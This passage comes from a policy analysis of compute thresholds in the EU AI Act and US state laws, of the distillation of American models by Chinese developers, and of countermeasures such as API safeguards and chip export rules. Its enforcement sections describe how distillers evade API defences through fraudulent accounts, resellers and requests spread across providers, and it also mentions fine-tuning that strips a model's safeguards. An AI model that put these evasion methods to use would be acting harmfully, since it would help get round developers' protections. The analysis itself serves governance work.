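The sum is still about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 35% of the EU threshold and 3.5% of California's. Buying 400 billion tokens of answers, the high estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, would bring the total to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below both thresholds.

**A company that fine-tunes a trillion-parameter open-weight model.** Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token and its original developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The company then fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens:

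- original training: 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- fine-tuning: 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

The fine-tuning used 0.025% of the original model's training compute. To reach the Commission's threshold of one-third of that compute, the company would have to train on more than 13 trillion tokens.

Suppose a system combines three models without new training, and each model used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU or 6 × 10²⁵ in the two states, which is 60% of the relevant threshold. Together they used 1.8 times the threshold, but none of the laws adds up the compute of separate models.

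| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | New York's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled student | No presumption of systemic risk | No | Only if it cost over $5 million and came from a large developer |
| Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | No, but the original provider has systemic-risk duties | No; even the original model is at 12% of the threshold | No |
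| Combined system | No, unless one of its models has systemic risk | No | No |

If Alibaba or another company trained the student's base model, the student's developer normally wouldn't even count as a provider under EU rules, because the distillation step used about 0.02% of the base model's compute. The Commission could still designate the student if it proved as capable as the most advanced models.

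Under New York's 2025 bill, whether the student model was covered would have depended on the meaning of "final training run", because only computing in that run counted towards the model's cost. The distillation step alone costs roughly $1,000 to $5,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. Including the base model raises the cost to between $4 million and $20 million, which could fall below or above the bill's $5 million threshold.

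The clause would probably also have missed the Chinese companies in the distillation dispute. By Denain and Wu's estimates, MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less on a year of final training runs than the $100 million threshold for a large developer. The clause would have worked better on the small models that frontier developers distil from their own large ones.

### Which gaps better drafting could close

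Some of these gaps come from wording that lawmakers or officials could change. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. But a developer just above the threshold could apparently publish its own synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. The Commission could close that gap by counting synthetic data that the developer made, even if the developer has published it.

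The Commission also treats combined models unevenly. If a developer merged the weights of three of its models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission would count 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and presume systemic risk. If the developer connected the same models with a router instead, the Commission would assess each one separately, even though the routed system may well be more capable than the merged model.

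*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes another loophole, in which a company trains a teacher above the EU threshold but sells only a smaller student in Europe. The Commission's later guidelines partly address this, because they treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is "essential" to a product for others. They don't settle whether generating a student's training data qualifies. California and New York avoid the problem by defining a frontier developer by the models it trains, whether or not it sells them.

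New York's legislature had already written a clause that covered some distilled models, so leaving distilled models out of the final law was a political choice.

Fine-tuning is a harder problem because it can take so little compute. The longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment trained models on about 305 million tokens. Doing that to the trillion-parameter model would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of 1% of its original compute. A compute threshold low enough to cover this would also cover a huge number of harmless projects. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. The Commission could instead ask whether someone had removed a model's safeguards, since its underlying test already includes a significant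 change in systemic risk, but it would still have to find the people who removed them.

Any rule based on training can miss combined systems, because building one involves no training. Harned gives the example of six openly available models that together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, although each was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A legislature can regulate such systems, but it has to identify them by something other than training compute.

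### Three problems with compute as a measure

Compute has become a worse guide to capability even for single models, according to an October 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a better model.

Their first concern is that some training improves a model much more per operation than other training. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional reasoning training and more computing time for each question. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. They guess that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could receive 10% more and reason much better, yet finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold.

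They also point to computing that the usual totals omit, including the training of teachers and reward models. Their example of a large saving from distillation is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of computing. It took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, although they call that an extreme case. The EU counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data toward its total, while President Biden's executive order did not.

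Tools and inference compute can still make a model more capable after training ends, and no method of counting training operations can measure the gain.

The paper still argues that compute can help officials choose which models to examine, partly because auditors can check it after training and officials can compare it between companies. On that view, missing a student model matters less if officials have already examined its teacher and know which abilities may spread. It matters more if the law's safety duties are meant to apply to every model with those abilities.

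### Proposed repairs

Researchers have suggested several ways to close the gaps. All of them would still cover the closed model, but they have different effects on the other three cases:

| Proposal | Distilled student | Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all upstream compute | If the same company trained the teacher | No | No |
| Cover every student of a covered teacher | Yes | No | No |
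| Lower the threshold tenfold for students | Yes in the EU, no in the US | No | No |
| Count unusually high inference compute | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Test capabilities | If it performs well enough | If the modified model performs well enough | Only if officials test whole systems |
| Regulate large developers | If a large developer makes it | If the company is a large developer | If a large developer builds it |

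### Counting all upstream compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count everything they spend on a project, including on training a teacher model, creating datasets and trying versions they later abandon. It also recommends itemised reports that officials can audit, and separate thresholds for cost and compute because each can reveal what the other misses. For example, data written by people costs a lot of money but takes no computing.

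They cite DeepSeek-V3's reported cost as an example of a total that is too narrow. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of R1, the model that had served as V3's teacher. But DeepSeek also built R1 on V3, so officials would need a rule against counting the same training twice.

If the company that made the closed model also makes the student, full accounting gives 5 × 10²⁶ + 3.5 × 10²⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and every law would cover the student. But Casper and colleagues exempt free, open resources, because their history is often impossible to trace and anyone can already use them. An outsider who downloads the base model and buys the answers would therefore apparently count only the compute for generating the answers and training on them, or about 10²² FLOP. The Commission's current count is higher because it includes the base model. Under the same exemption,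 the company that fine-tunes an open-weight model would count only its own 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A developer could exploit the exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it without counting the earlier training toward its total. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. The same principle would stop a developer from reducing its total by publishing its synthetic data.

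The main objection to counting all research compute is that research rarely belongs to one model. If a developer that spent as OpenAI did in 2024 had to assign all its research compute to its released models, the total for each could rise roughly tenfold, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would work more like one of 10²⁵. Companies and officials could also disagree about which model an experiment was for.

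### How a student's developer could know its teacher's compute

Outsiders usually can't find out how much compute a closed teacher model used. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, and they point out that a developer at least knows what it paid for the teacher's answers. But a dataset the size of DeepSeek's would cost only about $100,000, and a cost threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary projects.

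The EU asks providers to estimate their own compute to within 30%. Outsiders can't estimate it that accurately. Denain and Wu's estimate for one MiniMax model, for example, spans a tenfold range.

A rule could avoid the estimate by depending only on whether the teacher was above the threshold. Providers already have to give the Commission their figures, so the Commission could publish a list of covered models without revealing how much compute each one used. The student's developer could then assume that a teacher not on the list was below the threshold. The Commission's fallback figures for companies that modify a model similarly let them apply the rule without knowing the true number.

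A list would help honest developers who know which teacher they used. A developer that used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers has little reason to declare them. A list also wouldn't help with public datasets whose answers come from several models, or with web pages that contain a chatbot's text. The law would also have to specify how many of a teacher's answers a model must be trained on to count as its student.

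### Special rules for distilled and reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules for distillation. The first would cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. It would cover the 32-billion-parameter student under all the laws. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States. At 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the student would exceed only the EU threshold.

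The factor of ten comes from experiments in which students needed roughly a tenth of the compute or were roughly a tenth of the size. The results vary widely. In one set of experiments the best students saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5, while a student of Meta's LLaMA 2 used 50 times less. Since Epoch AI doubts that the saving reaches tenfold across a broad range of abilities, a fixed factor of ten would probably treat many students as more capable than they are.

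If a law covered every student model, someone who distilled a weak model for a few thousand dollars could face duties meant for a frontier company. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six developed Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A minimum cost like New York's $5 million would protect such teams, but it would also exempt cheap students that learn one dangerous skill well.

For fine-tuning, they would count the extra compute once it exceeds 15% of the original. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. An improvement of 2% is about the smallest that a test can reliably detect, and it requires

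0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. The trillion-parameter model would need about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning to reach 15%, or 600 times what the company used. The rule can identify a large retraining run that a developer calls fine-tuning, but it can't identify a small change that makes a model dangerous.

Pistillo and Villalobos would also convert unusually high inference compute into training compute. In one mathematics test, generating ten times as many answers improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. If the combined system's models were each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a similar ratio applies, ten attempts per question would give each an effective training compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold. But users often decide how many attempts to make, so a developer's legal duties could depend on how much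 inference compute its customers use. The conversion rate also differs from task to task.

### Testing capabilities

A law could avoid these conversions by regulating models based on their capabilities. The EU already does this in principle, since compute only creates a presumption about capabilities. An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

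The Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise as capabilities improve, so a student model that matches last year's best models might avoid the stricter duties even if those models were dangerous. A fixed standard like the one in the SB 1047 draft would still cover that student, but it would also cover a growing number of ordinary models as training gets cheaper. A standard tied to a specific dangerous capability, such as writing working exploits, would avoid both problems if officials could measure that capability reliably.

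In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Capabilities are hardest to judge during training, when some risks may first appear. A developer would also have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding it brought new duties. Independent testing would reduce that incentive, but officials would first have to decide which models to test, and compute is useful for that decision.

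A capability test may give the wrong result for a company that fine-tunes a model, because removing safeguards can leave the scores unchanged while making the model much easier to misuse. A test of a combined system has to cover the whole product.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that companies' spending changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the rule less often. Officials would also avoid many disputes over how to count compute, such as whether a training run that fails and restarts counts twice.

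This approach covers risks that no model threshold can. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or run hundreds of small models that together are as dangerous as one large model. It might also own a capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it, and the two together could create a risk that neither creates alone.

The developer of the closed model would very probably exceed the $1 billion threshold, since training the model once would cost at least $600 million. Any student model or combined system from the same company would then come under the same regime without a separate definition. California and New York already regulate partly by company size, because they reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But they apply that test only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and a well-funded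 start-up with few customers could train one and still avoid the heavier duties.

The most important objection here is that capabilities spread to companies below the line. MiniMax and Z.ai probably spent well under $1 billion in the periods that Denain and Wu studied, even counting staff and other expenses on top of R&D computing. A lower line would include them, along with many companies that pose little risk. Officials can learn a lot about new capabilities from a rule for the largest developers, but the rule doesn't put duties on most of the companies that later copy those capabilities.

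Lawmakers can partly make up for this by giving the original developer duties concerning later copies. New York's 2025 bill required a large developer's testing plan to address whether others could modify its model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. The requirement would have applied to the closed model in the first case, and its developer would have had to consider the dangers in the other three before release. The developer could then weaken a capability or limit access, but it couldn't control what outsiders did with answers or weights they already had.

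## Where enforcement can still take hold

Even a well-drafted law works only if someone can find the companies it covers and make them comply. Several kinds of business stand between a new capability and the people who want to copy or use it. Developers sell access to closed models, cloud companies and resellers pass requests on to those models, data centres rent out chips, and other companies host open-weight models. In 2026, American companies and officials focused on access to closed models and to chips.

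### The developer's own API

CNAS sorts the evidence of unauthorised distillation into four kinds. Prompts show what a customer wants, such as written reasoning in large quantities. Account details show who the customer claims to be, and network data shows where the requests come from. Behaviour over time can reveal a campaign that no single request would, for example when many accounts send similar prompts. A developer sees nearly all of this on its own API and has a strong reason to act, because a copy of its model competes with the original.

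In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The safeguards mainly protect the model's written reasoning. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. It also caps persistent offenders' usage, charges them for blocked requests or bans them. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

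Anthropic made this measurement itself and can count only the extraction it notices, so the figure would also have fallen if distillers had become better at hiding. A large percentage cut can also leave a useful amount of data. A 90% cut to 400 billion tokens, the high estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together in February, leaves 40 billion, and a 99% cut leaves 4 billion. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, and DeepSeek's whole R1 dataset had about 4.3 billion. A 90% cut might barely hinder a distiller that chose its prompts well, while a 99% cut would make it much harder to copy a wide range of skills.

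The safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. It puts its false positive rate below 0.1%, but at a rate of 0.1%, a service that checked 100 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them.

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI suggested a less visible defence in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful to them. An honest customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer whose request is blocked knows about it and can complain.

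Lambert calls the companies' campaign regulatory capture, meaning that they are using the government to hold back competitors, and he asks why they can't secure their own APIs. If Anthropic's October figures are right, they partly support him, because one company stopped most of the extraction without a new law. But distillers blocked by one company can turn to another's models, as Moonshot reportedly did with Google's and Meta's. And no API safeguard can protect a model whose weights are public, such as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published and the agencies list among the models that Moonshot distilled.

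### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Every request to a closed model passes through a company that can refuse it, so a government can cut off users by ordering the company to stop serving them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time.

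The order shows how quickly a government can withdraw a closed model. But that power is imprecise, since American customers lost the models too. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality in advance. Collecting that information would be expensive, and many users would object. Users could also switch to other models or combine several of them. The shutdown was temporary for this family of models, because the public could use Fable 5.1 by the autumn.

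The order also departed from the government's earlier interpretation of export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had long held that a foreigner's use of a program on an American server wasn't an export if the foreigner didn't download the program or receive controlled technology. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company challenging a similar order could cite that history.

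### Cloud companies and resellers

Many customers never deal with the developer. They reach its models through a cloud company, or through a routing service that sends requests to many companies' models. Others buy access from unauthorised resellers, which serve people in countries where the developer doesn't sell. CNAS compares what each business knows and whether it has a reason to act:

| Business | What it can see | Reason to stop distillation | Main obstacle |
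|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own API | Nearly everything about the request and the account | Strong | It can't see requests that customers send through other companies |
| Cloud company | Nearly everything, for the models it hosts | Moderate, because it profits from offering many developers' models | Its privacy promises limit what it can share |
| Routing service, such as OpenRouter | Which customer sent a request | Weak, because it earns more from more requests | It has no duty to tell the developer |
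| Unauthorised reseller | Anything from very little to the full text of requests | None, because it sells concealment | It often operates where enforcement is uneven |

A distiller can spread its requests among several of these businesses, so that each sees only part of the campaign. The obvious remedy is for them to share information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to help its members do this, but in June CNAS noted that xAI wasn't a member. CNAS wants the forum to include xAI and American routing services.

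American companies are cautious about sharing information about distillation because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors and the Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' messages and records. The act lets a provider disclose some information to protect its own rights or property, but it isn't settled whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say that companies may share signs of distillation that don't reveal what customers wrote.

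It also suggests a method that internet companies already use against terrorist material. Each company would convert a suspicious prompt into a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and add it to a shared database. If two companies entered the same code, they would know that someone had sent the same prompt to both, without showing each other any customer's words. An exact hash changes when the text does, so matching reworded prompts would need a method that tolerates small differences.

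Resellers that use false credentials to get access may be committing wire fraud or a computer crime under existing US law, according to CNAS. Prosecution is difficult, though, because the operators are abroad and can start again under another name. Microsoft sued the operators of one such service in December 2024, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Another reseller lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses. To stop a business like that, enforcement has to raise that cost above what its customers will pay.

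Purchased conversations are harder to police. Some resellers can read the requests they forward, so they could store the conversations and sell them as training data. The buyer would not need an account, and the developer would see only ordinary customer requests. The terms of use bind the person who opened the account, but it is much less clear what an American company could do about a buyer abroad. Hiding a model's reasoning limits the damage by keeping that reasoning out of the stored conversations.

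### What Washington has done about distillation

In April 2026, the White House issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign organisations, mainly in China, to distil American frontier models. According to CNAS, the memorandum committed the government to sharing information with American AI companies and previewed steps to hold the foreign organisations accountable.

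Congress has considered stronger measures. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The State Department would have to identify and publicly name foreign organisations that extract capabilities from closed American models. Officials would then have to decide whether to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and stop Americans from doing business with it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own.

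The bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Treasury threatened to act without a new law. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property, as Güldoğan (2026) reports in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's, according to The Straits Times. This suggests the government hadn't yet punished any company for distillation.

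Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from using American models. CNAS said in June that BIS didn't count cloud computing or API answers as items it controls, so an American company might be free to answer a listed company's requests. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency and ban Americans from providing AI services to designated companies. CNAS would start with the resellers and threaten the Chinese developers with full sanctions if they continued.

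The government would also need evidence that stands up to scrutiny. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the "critical core" of their development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort rather than of how much the models improved. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of the two DeepSeek models, but a company fighting sanctions would raise the discrepancy.

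The Chinese government doesn't accept that distillation is wrong in itself. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique in AI development and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to an unnamed US official quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation for industrial uses. Chinese policy documents encourage the technique but contain no instruction for companies to use American models as teachers.

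Some agreement may still be possible. Chinese developers have asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. A shared rule against false accounts seems more achievable than one against distillation, because American developers distil models too.

### The November rule on renting chips

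American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but didn't clearly bar them from renting the same chips abroad. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS didn't say whether the rule covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes.

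An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses these rentals directly. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know, or have reason to know, that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains several features that make the rule hard to avoid:

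- Data centres that work together as one pool of computing power count as one.
- The limit also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
- Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are, and a refusal to provide that information counts as a warning sign.
- The duty stays with the chips, so an owner who later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence too.

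The only exception is for computing used exclusively by systems that recommend products or content. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide each application individually, so officials can block a large rental, but the rule doesn't ban all of them.

BIS also tightened controls on countries where the chips were going, and now requires a licence for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved organisations.

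### What the limit means in hardware

BIS set the limit at 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, and a chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

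A data centre can therefore provide at most 757 H100s without crossing the limit. Reuters' figure of roughly 750 is a fair approximation.

Dividing the limit by 16 gives the maximum speed at that precision, 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips achieve 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 386 days

The type of chip hardly affects this result, because a data centre with faster chips reaches the limit with fewer of them. Numerical precision and efficiency matter more. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit would cut the time to about 193 days. With 16-bit numbers and chips running at 25% of peak speed, the run would take 617 days.

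The same calculation shows what a company could do at the limit, using 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed:

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of distillation for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 46 minutes |
| Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 42 days |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 224 days |
| A model at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 386 days |
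| Pre-training Kimi K3, by the rough estimate above | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 2 years |
| A model at California's and New York's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

The rule therefore doesn't stop anyone from distilling a student from an existing base model, and it leaves enough computing power to train a good medium-sized model. However, a company that wants to train the next large open-weight model needs a licence, a large supply of chips in China, or several data centres that BIS doesn't treat as linked. But those centres would have to exchange results regularly to train one model, and BIS could then argue that they were operating as one pool.

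### Doubts about the chip rule

The rule is open to legal challenge. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power as a service fell outside export controls. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS now seems to be claiming wider authority under an existing law. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have explicitly granted it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government.

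BIS says large rentals of restricted chips to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review. On that reading, any company that rented Moonshot the restricted chips it allegedly used in Thailand was already breaking the rules. BIS's position could help officials punish past rentals, but many data centre operators would reply that BIS had told the industry something different.

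The restriction also leaves out chips that American law doesn't cover. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on Chinese chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but thinks the pressure could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

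Chan's account also bears on whether distillation makes chip controls pointless. He says safeguards against distillation take effect sooner, because they interfere with the post-training that improves a model between major releases. Limits on computing have a larger effect on pre-training the next flagship model. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. Anthropic benefits from both restrictions, but the computing figures support its argument.

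### Hosts of open-weight models

Published weights can't be recalled, but most people use the largest models, such as Kimi K3, through a hosting company. A host knows who its customers are, and it can refuse to offer a model, filter out dangerous requests or ban customers who misuse it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host models from Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation, according to CNAS. A government could therefore act on much of the ordinary commercial use of these models through companies it already regulates.

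Rules for hosts are less useful against a determined attacker. A criminal group with its own chips doesn't need a host, and an attacker who needs one can look in another country. A cloud company that only rents out machines may be unable to tell a modified model without safeguards from any other private model. People can run smaller models at home, where rules for hosts don't apply. Such rules would also require hosts to inspect customers' requests more closely, and many businesses choose a cloud company because it promises not to do that.

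Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". Before publication, one company usually holds the weights, and a government with authority over that company can order it to wait. The American government has no such authority over Moonshot or Z.ai. It can influence them mainly by limiting their access to the chips they need, and it can restrict how Americans use their models.

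American export law now relies even more on controlling chips. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule formally removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The removal made little practical difference because the government had already said it wouldn't enforce the wider set of rules that included this control.

### How to tell whether a measure works

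The number of accounts a company bans shows that it is trying, but a distiller may have replaced those accounts. It would be better for independent testers to try to extract data before and after a developer adds a safeguard, a kind of testing CNAS recommends. The testers could then train the same small student model on each set of data and compare the results. That would measure how much useful data a distiller could still extract, which Anthropic's count of tokens doesn't. The developer should also report how many legitimate customers it blocked by mistake.

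Officials could publish how much computing power they have licensed and refused under the chip rule. Researchers could also compare companies that depend on overseas data centres with companies that mostly use chips in China. If the rule works as intended, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than Z.ai and DeepSeek. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because the rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship, according to a source who spoke to Reuters.

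A longer open-weight lag would matter most to a regulator who wants to give defenders time. But estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to nearly seven, so researchers would struggle to detect a change of a month or two. Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to one measure, because Anthropic's safeguards and the chip rule came within six weeks of each other.

The evidence so far is thin. It is mostly Anthropic's own figures and a Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, in which anonymous sources said safeguards had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of Z.ai's failure to release GLM-5.5 that month. The safeguards are a more plausible cause, although large training projects are often late for other reasons. In the same week as the rule, The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150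 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The timing suggests that the rule was already affecting decisions, but Moonshot declined to explain.

Moonshot's next major release will be a better test. On its usual schedule, Kimi K4 would appear in January 2027 rather than around the middle of the year. If it arrives on time and improves as much as usual, that would be strong evidence that enforcement had little immediate effect on the company it should hurt most.

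## Which rules still work after a capability has spread

Enforcement can slow the spread of a capability, but copies usually appear eventually, and some rules are then much more useful than others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A "frontier target" is whatever the most advanced systems can do at the time, while a "fixed-capability target" is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Officials can pursue a frontier target by watching the few companies that carry out the largest training runs. But a fixed capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so a rule that restricts access to it must cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Officials would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because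 ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

How much a rule loses also depends on who has to obey it:

| Kind of rule | Who must comply | What it still achieves once others have the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and safety reporting | The developers of the newest models | Officials still learn early what is coming |
| Review before release | The same developers | Warning, and better safeguards on the reviewed model |
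| Limits on publishing weights | Developers in the country that passes the law | Little, if a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model |
| Rules on use, and liability | Users and operators | Most of its effect, wherever courts can reach them |
| Purchasing and disclosure rules | Government agencies and domestic companies | Less dependence on foreign models, but little protection from criminals |
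| Public investment in defence | No private company | All of its effect |
| International cap on training | Every country able to train large models | Fewer new capabilities to copy, but no recall of old ones |

### Reporting by frontier developers

Two bills in the US Congress would create national reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require frontier developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to cover. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says developers of those models would have to report dangerous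 activity within seven days of discovering it.

The spread of capabilities makes these reports more useful in one respect. If a developer tells officials that its new model can attack critical infrastructure, the officials can expect an open-weight model to be able to do the same within months. The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers the theft of model weights. A thief has the capability immediately, so without a report, defenders might not know that they had lost those months to prepare.

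Because the bill uses capability thresholds, it could also cover a distilled model trained with very little compute. But a Chinese developer has little reason to file reports with the US government, and nobody has to report what a criminal does with a downloaded copy. As more people use copies, officials will therefore learn of a smaller share of incidents, even if they remain well informed about the newest American models.

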